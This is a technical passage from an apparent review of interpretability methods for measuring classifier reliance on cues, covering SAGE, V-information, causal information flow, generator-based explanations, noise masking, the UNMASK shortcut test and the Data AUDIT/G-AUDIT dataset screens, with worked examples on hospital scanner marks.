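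That requirement suits someone who wants the smallest sufficient set of cues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such scoring methods, likewise warns against using a global Shapley score to select features. But as a measure of reliance, the requirement has the same drawback as conditional mutual information: exact duplicates each score zero, even if the classifier would fail without the pair. (Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no cue is an exact function of the others and suggest filtering out duplicates beforehand.) At hospital A, the ideal classifier loses 0.081 bits when only the lesion is dropped and 0.405 bits when only the mark is dropped. It loses the remaining 0.309 bits only when both cues are missing. SAGE divides those bits equally between the two cues by a fairness convention, so the equal split isn't a finding about the classifier.

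### How well SAGE does in practice

Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with simpler scores on five datasets: bank marketing calls, bicycle rentals, credit applications, gene activity in breast cancers, and handwritten digits. The simpler scores included those obtained by shuffling one feature's values among the examples, training a model on one feature alone, and training a model without one feature. To test the scores, they drew thousands of random subsets of the features, trained a new model on each, and checked whether the total score of a subset's features correlated with the new model's performance.

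| Correlation with retrained performance | Bank | Bicycles | Credit | Cancer | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Shuffling one feature | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| One feature alone | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Leaving one feature out | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

These results are evidence against leaving out one feature at a time, which fails when other features can replace the missing one. They are barely evidence for SAGE over shuffling, since the two agree to two decimal places on every dataset. The correlation of 0.49 for digits shows that adding up scores for single pixels poorly predicts how much a group of pixels helps the classifier. Because Covert and colleagues filled in the hidden features with values from the whole dataset, the experiment doesn't test the version of SAGE that has the exact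 link to mutual information.

SAGE did better when they chose pixels by score and retrained the classifier on those pixels. Digit classifiers trained on its top-scoring pixels were more accurate than those trained on any rival method's top pixels. Its lowest-scoring pixels were close to useless, though scoring pixels with one-pixel models was slightly better for identifying useless ones. The obvious alternative to SAGE, computing Shapley values for each example and averaging them, took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many evaluations of the model.

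In perhaps the most useful experiment, Covert and colleagues took a working model that predicted which bank customers would accept an offer and corrupted one feature at a time in the test data. When they moved every month forward by one, the model's accuracy dropped and the month's SAGE score fell well below its earlier value. Changing the units of call duration also changed that feature's score. A bank couldn't identify the corrupted feature from the drop in accuracy alone.

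### Information that a given kind of model can extract

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted message carries as much information about its subject as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a practical classifier can't extract that information.

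Their measure, V-information, counts only what a given family V of models can extract. Define H_V(Y|X) as the lowest expected cross-entropy that any model in the family achieves with the input X, and H_V(Y) as the lowest it achieves without any input. Then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible model, V-information is ordinary mutual information. For any smaller family, Xu and colleagues require that a model can always ignore its input, which ensures that V-information is never negative. V-information is not symmetric, because some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. For a given family, X may be highly informative about Y while Y is almost useless for predicting X.

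Processing the input can increase V-information. Suppose again that the input is two independent coin flips, and that the class Y records whether they differ. Let V be the classifiers that add up weighted inputs and convert the sum into a probability. No choice of weights does better than always answering 0.5, so the V-information is 0 bits. If a processing step first computes whether the flips differ and gives the classifiers the answer, the same family extracts 1 bit. The data processing inequality still holds, because the mutual information was already 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. V-information can therefore measure how much a network's late layers help a simple probe.

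Estimating V-information requires training two models. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) trained a language model such as BERT once on texts with their labels and once on empty texts with the same labels. The difference in average loss on new texts estimates the V-information. To study a cue, they transformed the texts to isolate it and repeated the procedure. In a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words carried most of the information that BERT could use. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, word order mattered little.

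These results show what BERT can learn from a cue alone. They don't show that a BERT trained on the full texts depends on the same 50 words, since it may have learned to use other evidence. V-information describes a dataset together with a family of models, whereas SAGE describes one trained classifier.

The measure also reflects falling confidence sooner than accuracy does, because a model can start giving the correct label a lower probability long before it gets the label wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes through the data. By the end, the V-information on new texts was at its lowest for all four, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

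The same calculation works for a single example. It takes the logarithm of the correct class's probability with the input and subtracts the logarithm of its probability without the input. For an ill patient at hospital A with the mark and no visible lesion, the ideal classifier gains log₂(0.770/0.5) = 0.62 bits. For a healthy patient with both cues, it loses 5.76 bits. A negative value means the classifier would have done better on that case by ignoring the image. Ethayarajh and colleagues found some wrongly labelled sentences among the most negative examples in a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

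### Cues that sway the output without helping

One objection to tying reliance to correctness is that a cue can control the output and still score zero. Suppose a classifier gives "ill" a probability of 0.9 when a cue is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and ignores everything else. Half the patients are ill, and the cue agrees with the diagnosis equally often among ill and healthy patients. With a single cue, the SAGE score equals the predictive power.

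| How often the cue agrees with the diagnosis | 50% | 73.2% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive power in bits | −0.737 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Information between cue and drawn label, in bits | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

At 50% agreement, the cue carries no information about the diagnosis, yet it determines every decision. It raises the average loss from 1 bit per patient to 1.737 bits, with a loss of 0.152 bits on half the patients and 3.322 on the rest. The middle column is more troubling because its score of zero gives no reason to suspect the cue, although the classifier follows it every time and is right in almost three cases out of four. A cue with 73.2% agreement carries 0.162 bits about the diagnosis, but the classifier is so overconfident that the divergence term cancels them exactly.

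Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the 50% case for squared error in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. Their model outputs a feature unrelated to the target, which raises the expected error from 1 to 2. They conclude that a non-zero value is evidence of a link between feature and target only if the model is optimal. For measuring reliance, the more important consequence is that a classifier may depend on a cue even if the cue's SAGE score is low or negative.

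SAGE can also measure sway, with one substitution. The investigator asks the classifier to predict a label drawn from its own output instead of the correct class. The classifier is ideal for that task by construction, so its predictive power equals the mutual information between the cues and the drawn label. This quantity is the last row of the table, and it doesn't depend on the diagnosis. Covert and colleagues describe the equivalent for squared error, where replacing the true value with the model's output turns SAGE into an older measure of how sensitive a function is to its inputs.

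An investigator can therefore report both sway and predictive power. If both are high, the cue changes the output and helps the classifier to be right. If sway is high but predictive power is low or negative, then probably either the cue is useless or corrupted or the classifier is overconfident, much as in the bank experiment. This answers the objection only if we accept that crediting a cue for correct answers doesn't by itself measure how much the classifier depends on it.

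Some negative scores come from the way hidden features are filled in. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on data with two nearly identical features, neither related to the target. The model learned to add 0.36 times one and subtract 0.36 times the other, so the two terms almost cancelled on real data. When the researchers filled in hidden features without regard to the visible ones, the terms no longer cancelled, and both features had negative predictive power. The shortcut of Luther and colleagues errs in the opposite direction because it skips cues that carry no information about the class. It would give the useless cue in the table a score of 0 instead of −0.737.

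### Confidence intervals

Covert and colleagues attach error bars to their scores, based on how much the credits vary between random draws. These intervals narrow with more draws even if the test set stays at the 111 patients in the breast cancer data, so they mainly show whether the calculation has run for long enough. The software paper *xplainfi* (2026) does not offer these intervals for statistical inference because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.

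*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, September 2026) provides confidence intervals with a proof of their coverage. The method splits the data into parts, learns how the features vary together from all but one part, and uses this to fill in hidden features with realistic values in the remaining part. Each observation in that part yields an estimate of a feature's contribution, and the spread of these estimates determines the width of the interval. Squaring the error of a noisy average would inflate the result, so Gnasso multiplies the errors of two independent averages, which is correct on average.

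The target is squared error against the model's own output, not against the truth, so the intervals concern sway despite the resemblance to SAGE. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) also constructs intervals for sway, using averages of SHAP values, the Shapley scores of individual outputs. For the contribution to correct prediction, Gnasso points to earlier work by Williamson and Feng, whose intervals for a related Shapley measure are valid in large samples.

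In simulations with 500 observations and five independent features, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true value in 91 to 96% of 100 repetitions, which is consistent with 95% given so few repetitions. But when two features had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and more data didn't help. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group. In another simulation, a feature that the model never used, but that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it did use, had a true score of 1.28 and tested as significant in all 60 repetitions. This result is correct for the quantity Gnasso chose to estimate, which measures more than the model's use of a feature. The proof assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no cues like the lesion and the mark.

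## Measuring what happens to the output when the cue is changed or hidden

People who say that a classifier relies on a scanner mark usually mean that its output would change if the mark changed. Unaltered images can't settle this causal claim, because in them the mark varies together with everything that tends to accompany it. The direct test is to alter only the mark and run the classifier again, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

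Causal claims are easier to test for classifiers than for patients or economies, where nobody can replay the past with one fact changed. An investigator can run a classifier as often as necessary on any image, including images that no hospital would produce. However, it is hard to change one cue without changing anything else, and critics also object that altered images may be too unrealistic to be informative.

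### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, showed how to measure a causal effect in bits. They compare the problem to tracking water in a river by adding dye. The river doesn't normally contain the dye, so any dye that hydrologists find downstream must have come from where they added it. Similarly, if an experimenter sets a cue at random, the cue is unrelated to anything else in the image, so any information about it in the output must have come from the cue itself.

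Write do(c) for an intervention that sets the cue to the value c, whatever would otherwise have determined it. The information flow from a cue C to the output f is

I(C→f) = Σ p(c) Σ p(f|do(c)) log₂ [p(f|do(c)) / Σ p(c′) p(f|do(c′))],

where the sums run over the values of the cue and the possible outputs. Mutual information has the same formula with p(f|c) in place of p(f|do(c)). The difference is that p(f|c) describes images in which the cue happens to have the value c, and p(f|do(c)) describes images in which someone has given it that value.

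For the classifier that copies the scanner mark at hospital A, this difference removes the misleading 0.309 bits for the lesion. If an experimenter paints lesions in or out at random, the mark stays as it was, and the classifier says "ill" in half of the images either way. Every logarithm in the formula is then log₂ 1, so the flow from the lesion is 0 bits. If the experimenter instead sets the mark with a fair coin, the classifier says "ill" whenever the coin puts the mark in, and

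I(S→f) = ½ log₂ (1/0.5) + ½ log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit.

Unlike mutual information, information flow has a direction. The flow from the decision to the cue is zero because changing the decision doesn't change the image. The flow also depends on how often the cue takes each value, which may differ between hospitals. A cue that is present in every image has a flow of zero at its natural frequency, even if removing it would reverse every decision. Setting the cue by coin flip removes this dependence on its natural frequency.

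Changing one cue at a time can still miss a cue that matters only in combination with another. Suppose a classifier outputs "ill" when exactly one of two cues, a lesion and a mark, is present. Painting in a lesion reverses its decision on every image, but half change to "ill" and half to "healthy", so the overall proportions stay the same and the flow is zero. Ay and Polani therefore also define a flow, written I(C→f|do(S)), in which the experimenter sets the other variables too. In this example, it is the average flow from the lesion when the experimenter has fixed the mark.

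| Bits at hospital A | Copies the mark | Requires both cues | Requires exactly one cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I(f;C) | 0.309 | 0.630 | 0 |
| I(C→f) | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| I(f;C\|S) | 0 | 0.345 | 0.691 |
| I(C→f\|do(S)) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the last two classifiers, conditional mutual information is lower than the flow with the mark fixed, because lesion and mark usually agree and the lesion therefore varies little among images with the same mark. An experimenter can create images with the missing combinations of lesion and mark.

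This matters most when two cues always occur together. In an example adapted from Ay and Polani, two scanner marks are both present in half of the images and both absent in the other half. One classifier copies the left mark. Another copies the left mark when the two marks agree and otherwise decides at random. On unaltered images, the classifiers make identical decisions, and the conditional mutual information between the left mark and the decision, given the right mark, is zero for both. When the experimenter sets the right mark, the information flow from the left mark to the decision is 1 bit for the first classifier and 0.31 bits for the second. No measure computed from unaltered images and the resulting decisions could distinguish the two classifiers, because both produce the same data.

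*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) introduced Quantitative Input Influence, a related family of measures that doesn't use bits. It measures how much an input influences a system's output by changing the values of inputs and observing how the decisions change. The Kurzweil Library's *How to make opaque AI decisionmaking accountable* gives the example of a moving company whose hiring system receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decision. To find out whether the system uses gender, the company can keep lifting ability fixed, vary gender and check whether the decision changes. The answer also matters legally, because lifting ability is a reasonable basis for hiring movers, while using gender may be discrimination.

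### Using a generator to find and change the cues

A hiring system receives gender as a separate input, which is easy to change. An image classifier receives only pixels, and changing a lesion realistically means changing many pixels together. Someone also has to suspect the cue before testing it. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, address both problems by training a neural network to generate images from a short list of numbers, called latent factors. Each factor should control one aspect of the image, such as colour or shape. The method divides the factors into a group α, which should influence the classifier, and a group β, which covers the remaining variation in the images. Training repeats four steps:

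1. The method draws every factor independently at random.
2. The generator turns the factors into images, and the classifier assigns class probabilities to them.
3. The method estimates the mutual information between α and a label drawn from those probabilities.
4. It adjusts the generator to increase this information while keeping the generated images similar to real ones.

Written as a formula, the generator maximises

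I(α;f) + λD,

where D measures how closely the generated images match the data and λ sets how much that counts. After training, an investigator varies one factor at a time and looks at how the image and the output change. The method requires access to the classifier's probabilities and to their gradients, meaning how each probability responds to tiny changes in the pixels. It doesn't require anyone to label the cues.

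The objective contains mutual information, although the aim is a causal explanation. This is legitimate because the factors are independent. The probability of an output given an observed α, and given an α that someone has set, are

p(f|α) = Σ p(β|α) p(f|α,β),

p(f|do(α)) = Σ p(β) p(f|α,β),

with integrals instead of sums for continuous factors. If α and β are independent, p(β|α) equals p(β), so both lines are the same and information flow equals mutual information. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues stress that the causal meaning of mutual information here rests on their model of how the images arise.

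The investigator also has to choose the number of factors and the value of λ. "Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers" recommends starting with no α factors and adding β factors until the images stop improving. The investigator then converts β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ after each conversion until the images are as good as before, and stops when further conversions no longer increase the α factors' influence on the classifier. If λ is too low, the factors may not describe separate aspects of the data. For an artificial classifier that responded only when two measurements were both high, both factors increased the two measurements together when λ was low. Raising λ separated the factors.

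For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the method used one α factor and seven β factors. Varying α changed the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 and changed the classifier's answer, while varying the β factors changed features such as thickness and slant but not the answer. A heatmap couldn't separate these two kinds of features, because the same pixels show both the shape of a loop and its thickness.

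In another test, the classifier sorted pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. The flow was large from the two α factors and small from the four β factors, but this mainly confirms that training worked, since the objective rewards a large flow from α. More persuasively, randomizing an α factor in validation images reduced the classifier's accuracy considerably, while randomizing a β factor hardly affected it.

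If the factors are correlated, flow and mutual information are no longer equal. Suppose the factors at hospital A were simply the lesion and the mark. For the copying classifier, the objective would assign the lesion 0.309 bits, although its flow is zero. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, argue that the most useful concepts tend to be correlated. In a set of letters, for example, the middle and bottom strokes of an E often occur together. Assuming that such factors are independent could therefore cause a large error in the estimated flow. Tran and colleagues instead estimate from the data how often each combination of factors occurs, and report that this measures the causal effect more accurately.

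Independent factors only partly solve the problem, because they may not correspond to the cues people care about. A generator could reproduce hospital A's combinations of cues perfectly with one factor for whether the mark is present and another for whether the lesion disagrees with the mark. These factors are independent, because the lesion disagrees with the mark in 18.5% of images whether or not the mark is present. But in images where the two cues agree, varying the "mark" factor makes the mark and the lesion appear or disappear together. An investigator who looked only at those images might conclude that the copying classifier uses the lesion. Varying the other factor would correct this mistake, since it changes the lesion while the mark and the output stay the same.

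A poor generator causes a different failure. If it can't draw the scanner mark, no factor controls the mark, and the explanation omits the cue the classifier relies on. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are less effective when the generator has too little capacity, and suggest using the value of I(α;f) to check whether the capacity is sufficient. The generator can be trained on images from any dataset, but the explanation can only reveal aspects that vary in that dataset.

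### Hiding regions with noise

An investigator can also hide a cue and see whether the classifier still reaches the right answer. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to hide parts of an image inside the network by adding noise to its feature maps. These are intermediate results, stored as grids of numbers in which each position corresponds roughly to a region of the image. The method replaces part of the signal at each position with noise, and tries to add as much noise as possible without losing the correct class. The positions that must stay clear supply the information needed to classify the image correctly.

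Let R be the original feature map and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each position. The rest of the network receives

Z = mR + (1 − m)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the feature it replaces. With m = 1, the signal passes unchanged. With m = 0, only noise passes.

The information that gets through is

I(R;Z) = E[D(P(Z|R)‖P(Z))].

P(Z|R) is easy to calculate because the noise follows a bell curve. P(Z) is not, because it depends on the feature maps of all possible images. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution Q(Z), in which every feature follows its own bell curve independently of the others. For any Q,

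log₂ [p(z|r)/p(z)] = log₂ [p(z|r)/q(z)] − log₂ [p(z)/q(z)].

Averaging both sides gives

I(R;Z) = E[D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))] − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)).

A divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only make the result larger:

I(R;Z) ≤ E[D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))].

The right-hand side is an upper bound in bits. For one feature that lies r standard deviations from its mean, it contributes

−log₂ (1 − m) + [(1 − m)² + m²r² − 1] / (2 ln 2).

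With m = 0.5, a feature at its mean contributes 0.459 bits, and a feature two standard deviations away contributes 1.180 bits. As m approaches 1, the contribution grows without limit. The scores therefore measure how much information the noisy version of the network needs, not how much the original network processes.

The method finds the mask by minimising the cross-entropy for the correct class plus w times the bound, where w sets how heavily each bit is penalised. The main version fits a new mask to each image in ten steps. Another version trains a second network to predict the mask, which is faster once that network is trained. The method then adds up the contributions at each position to get a heatmap in bits, and enlarges it to the size of the image.

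Schulz and colleagues compared the heatmaps with ten baselines on two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In a degradation test, they replaced small tiles of the image with a constant value, once starting from the highest-scoring tiles and once from the lowest. If a heatmap is good, the network's performance drops quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so a larger gap between the two performance curves is better. In a localisation test, they measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

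| | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | In the box, ResNet-50 | In the box, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, mask fitted to each image | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Noise, mask predicted by a network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Best baseline | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.441 |
| Hiding one patch at a time | 0.231 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Random scores | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

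The degradation columns are for tiles 14 pixels wide. The margins in the degradation test are too small to support much of a conclusion, especially because Schulz and colleagues tuned their own method for this test and used the recommended settings for the baselines. The margins in the box test are large, but that test relies on the assumption that a network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the source tag in a horse picture would score badly. Schulz and colleagues' check with randomised networks is better evidence that the heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. When they replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, the heatmaps from fitted masks changed substantially, while those from two other methods stayed similar even after much of the network had been randomised.

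The bound is zero at a position only if nothing but noise passes through, so a score of zero guarantees that the network doesn't need the information there, provided it still gives the correct class. When w is very high, the mask hides everything, so every score is low but the network fails. A score near zero also doesn't show that the original network ignores the region. Schulz and colleagues say the network might use it when there is no noise. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, the method can hide one dog because the other is sufficient, although both may affect the original output.

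A high score guarantees less. The bound may overestimate the information, partly because it treats features as independent and so can count the same information several times. More importantly, the mask can improve the network's answers by removing evidence for the wrong classes. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of test images correctly without noise, 98.4% with fitted masks at the recommended setting of w, and all of them at a lower setting. For many of the images that the network originally got wrong, the heatmap therefore shows which regions can support the correct answer, not which regions led to the network's original answer.

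### Removing a suspected shortcut from a text

Text is in some ways easier to alter than an image, because a language model can rewrite a sentence without a suspected cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use this to check whether classifiers depend on superficial patterns. Their main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure, which they published in August 2026, has five steps:

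1. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label, first in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A screening step checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
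4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. The classifier processes both versions. The pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

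GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and the procedure selected ten. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested two classifiers, one built on the language model BERT and the other on RoBERTa, training each three times. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same result in every training run. The table lists five of the patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

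| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average fall, in points | Text pairs | Exploited by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
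| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The formula for information flow can convert these falls into bits. For example, if removing a pattern lowered the average probability of a label from 0.80 to 0.65, and an experimenter included the pattern in half of the texts, the flow to a label drawn from the output would be 0.021 bits.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both classifiers, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. The conclusion is right in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because with only 27 pairs the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for some patterns that passed. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa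 is more convincing. Both received the same 78 pairs for the pattern that ends in "no" or "none", but only BERT's output changed significantly.

The rewriting is another source of error. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 98 had removed the pattern and 94 had kept the correct label. But among the 50 sentence pairs, five had shifted towards "neither", for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one rewrite in ten changes the correct label, a perfect classifier that ignored the pattern would lose up to 10 points on average, as much as several of the falls in the table. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the five cases as borderline, so the true effect is probably smaller. Label changes also can't easily explain why some rewrites affected BERT but left RoBERTa almost unchanged.

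The procedure also removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same text, so the fall may overstate each pattern's contribution. On online comments labelled as toxic or not, both classifiers exploited all ten selected patterns when the researchers removed them together. When they removed one pattern at a time, BERT's response to interjections was no longer significant. The largest fall, about 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". This is strong evidence that BERT uses insults, but not that they are a shortcut, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

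As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to film reviews, where the selected patterns were words such as "superb" and "terrible". Removing these words changed BERT's output by less than 1 point on average, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed the test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the rewrites had to preserve that opinion, so GPT-4o presumably replaced "superb" with other praise. If so, the test shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it doesn't measure how much BERT relies on words of praise in general.

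## Measuring which cues the data offer before any classifier is trained

Testing a finished classifier reveals a shortcut only after a hospital has collected its images and paid for training, so some researchers examine the data first. A classifier can learn to use a scanner mark only if the mark helps predict the diagnosis in the training images and leaves some trace in the pixels. Both conditions are properties of the dataset, so an auditor can measure them before training, and the results apply to every classifier later trained on the same images.

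In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into a screening procedure for medical images. The procedure starts with the attributes a dataset records for each image, such as the patient's age or the hospital. An attribute can act as a cue only if something in the image indicates it. For example, the colours in an image can indicate which hospital's camera took it.

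### Utility and detectability

The utility of an attribute T is the information it carries about the class:

utility = I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

To measure detectability, the auditor trains a neural network to predict the attribute from the image alone. Detectability is the information that the network's prediction T̂ carries about the true attribute, given the class:

detectability = I(T;T̂|Y) = H(T̂|Y) − H(T̂|T,Y).

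The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor calculates the utility from the records, without using the images.
2. The auditor divides the images, typically into three parts, trains the network on all but one and applies it to the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every image a prediction from a network that didn't train on it.
3. The auditor calculates the detectability from these predictions, and rescales both numbers to allow for entropy and chance agreement. A perfectly visible attribute then has a detectability of 1, and an invisible one a detectability of about 0.
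4. The auditor shuffles the attribute among similar cases many times and recalculates. The attribute counts as visible if the real detectability exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.
5. Attributes with high utility and high detectability become the main suspects, unless there is a medical reason for them to predict the diagnosis.

Step 5 needs a person with medical knowledge, because the scores alone would make hospital A's lesion a suspect too.

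The detectability formula conditions on the class because a network can predict an attribute that isn't in the image. Suppose the scanner at hospital A left no mark on its images, and only the records showed which machine took each one. A network could still predict the machine from the lesion, since both are correlated with illness. It would be right for 81.5% of images, and its predictions would carry 0.309 bits about the machine. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the lesion gives no information about the machine, so the conditional value is correctly 0.

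Conditioning on the diagnosis can hide a very good shortcut. If a mark appeared on every ill patient and on no healthy one, it would not vary among patients with the same diagnosis, so the conditional information would be 0 bits however large the mark was, and the audit would miss it. An auditor should therefore separately check any attribute whose utility is close to its maximum.

### Tests with planted artefacts

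Pavlak and colleagues tested the procedure on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions from two sites. Removing repeated images of the same lesion left 7,387. They added artefacts to these photographs and trained classifiers to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

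In the first experiment, they compressed 1,000 of the images strongly enough to leave visible damage, and drew a growing share of them from the malignant cases. They then tested the classifiers on a worst-case set in which every benign image had the damage and no malignant image did. As the artefact's utility in training increased, the AUC on this set fell quickly, eventually below chance. The classifiers had learned to associate the damage with malignancy, so they were systematically wrong when the test set reversed that association.

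In the second experiment, the researchers left the images unchanged and gave each one a made-up artefact label that was correlated with malignancy. Networks trained to predict this label did well above chance when the correlation was reasonably strong, which would normally suggest a visible artefact. But every 95% confidence interval for the conditional measure included zero, so it correctly gave no evidence of one.

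They also added random noise of decreasing strength, unrelated to malignancy, to check that conditioning didn't hide artefacts that were really there.

| Strength of the noise | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC of the network that looks for it | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Detectability | 0.997 | 0.050 | −0.0004 | −0.00005 |
| Shuffled values below the real one | 100% | 100% | 9% | 60% |

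The second column shows that an artefact with a low detectability score can still be detected. The score there is only 0.05, but the network has an AUC of 0.71, so it evidently detects some signal, and the shuffle test confirms this.

The experiment most relevant to trained classifiers tested 36 combinations of artefact and degree of correlation. The shuffle test classified 32 of them as visible. The other four all involved very mild compression, which had no measurable effect on the classifiers either. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops in AUC between test images with the training correlation and the worst-case set. The rankings by detectability and by drop in AUC agreed on roughly 86 to 90% of pairs (Kendall's τ between 0.72 and 0.80).

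The scores predicted the behaviour of trained classifiers quite well for artefacts that researchers planted and could remove. Real attributes are harder to assess because they occur together with others. When Pavlak and colleagues applied the audit to the attributes recorded for HAM10000, every attribute passed the visibility test. They left out age, sex and the lesion's place on the body, which are medically relevant, and ranked the rest by concern: image source, skin colour, rulers and ink markings. Image source was both the most detectable and the most useful for predicting malignancy, and they believe they were the first to document it as a potential shortcut.

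### Images, clinical notes and tables

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the audit to text and tables and called the result G-AUDIT. The main change is that the method now depends on whether the class causes the input. A disease changes the look of the skin, so for skin images the auditor still has to control for the class. In a table for predicting death in intensive care, the measurements come before the death, and controlling for the outcome would create false links. If injuries and infections both kill patients, a patient who died without injuries is more likely to have had an infection, even if the two are unrelated among patients in general. For such data, G-AUDIT uses the plain mutual information I(T;T̂).

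Where the class does affect the input, G-AUDIT trains a separate network for each class instead of conditioning in the formula, then pools all the predictions and calculates I(T;T̂). As described, this method can still make an attribute seem detectable only because it correlates with the class. If hospital A's machine left no mark, the network trained on ill patients could always predict that machine, and the one trained on healthy patients could always predict the other. The pooled predictions would match the diagnosis exactly and carry 0.714 bits about the machine, though neither network had detected it. When the inputs contain no trace of the attribute, this error can't exceed the attribute's utility, so it matters little in the skin images below, where utilities are small. In a dataset with a strong shortcut, the auditor should calculate the information within each class.

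The skin images came from ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 photographs.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with skin. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same square, but the networks could still recover the original height and width, so something else in the pixels must differ between the sources.

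For a yes-or-no attribute and two equally common classes, a utility of 0.052 would mean that the attribute agrees with the diagnosis in about 63% of cases. To translate such values into a possible loss of performance, Drenkow and colleagues add a fully visible artefact with a known utility, train a classifier, and compare its AUC on ordinary test images with its AUC on images where the artefact always indicates the wrong class. At the utilities in the top three rows, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is meant as an approximate upper limit, because a cue that agreed with the class only slightly more often than not in training is always wrong in the altered test images, which would happen in few real clinics. But the limit applies to one attribute at a time, and a classifier may use several.

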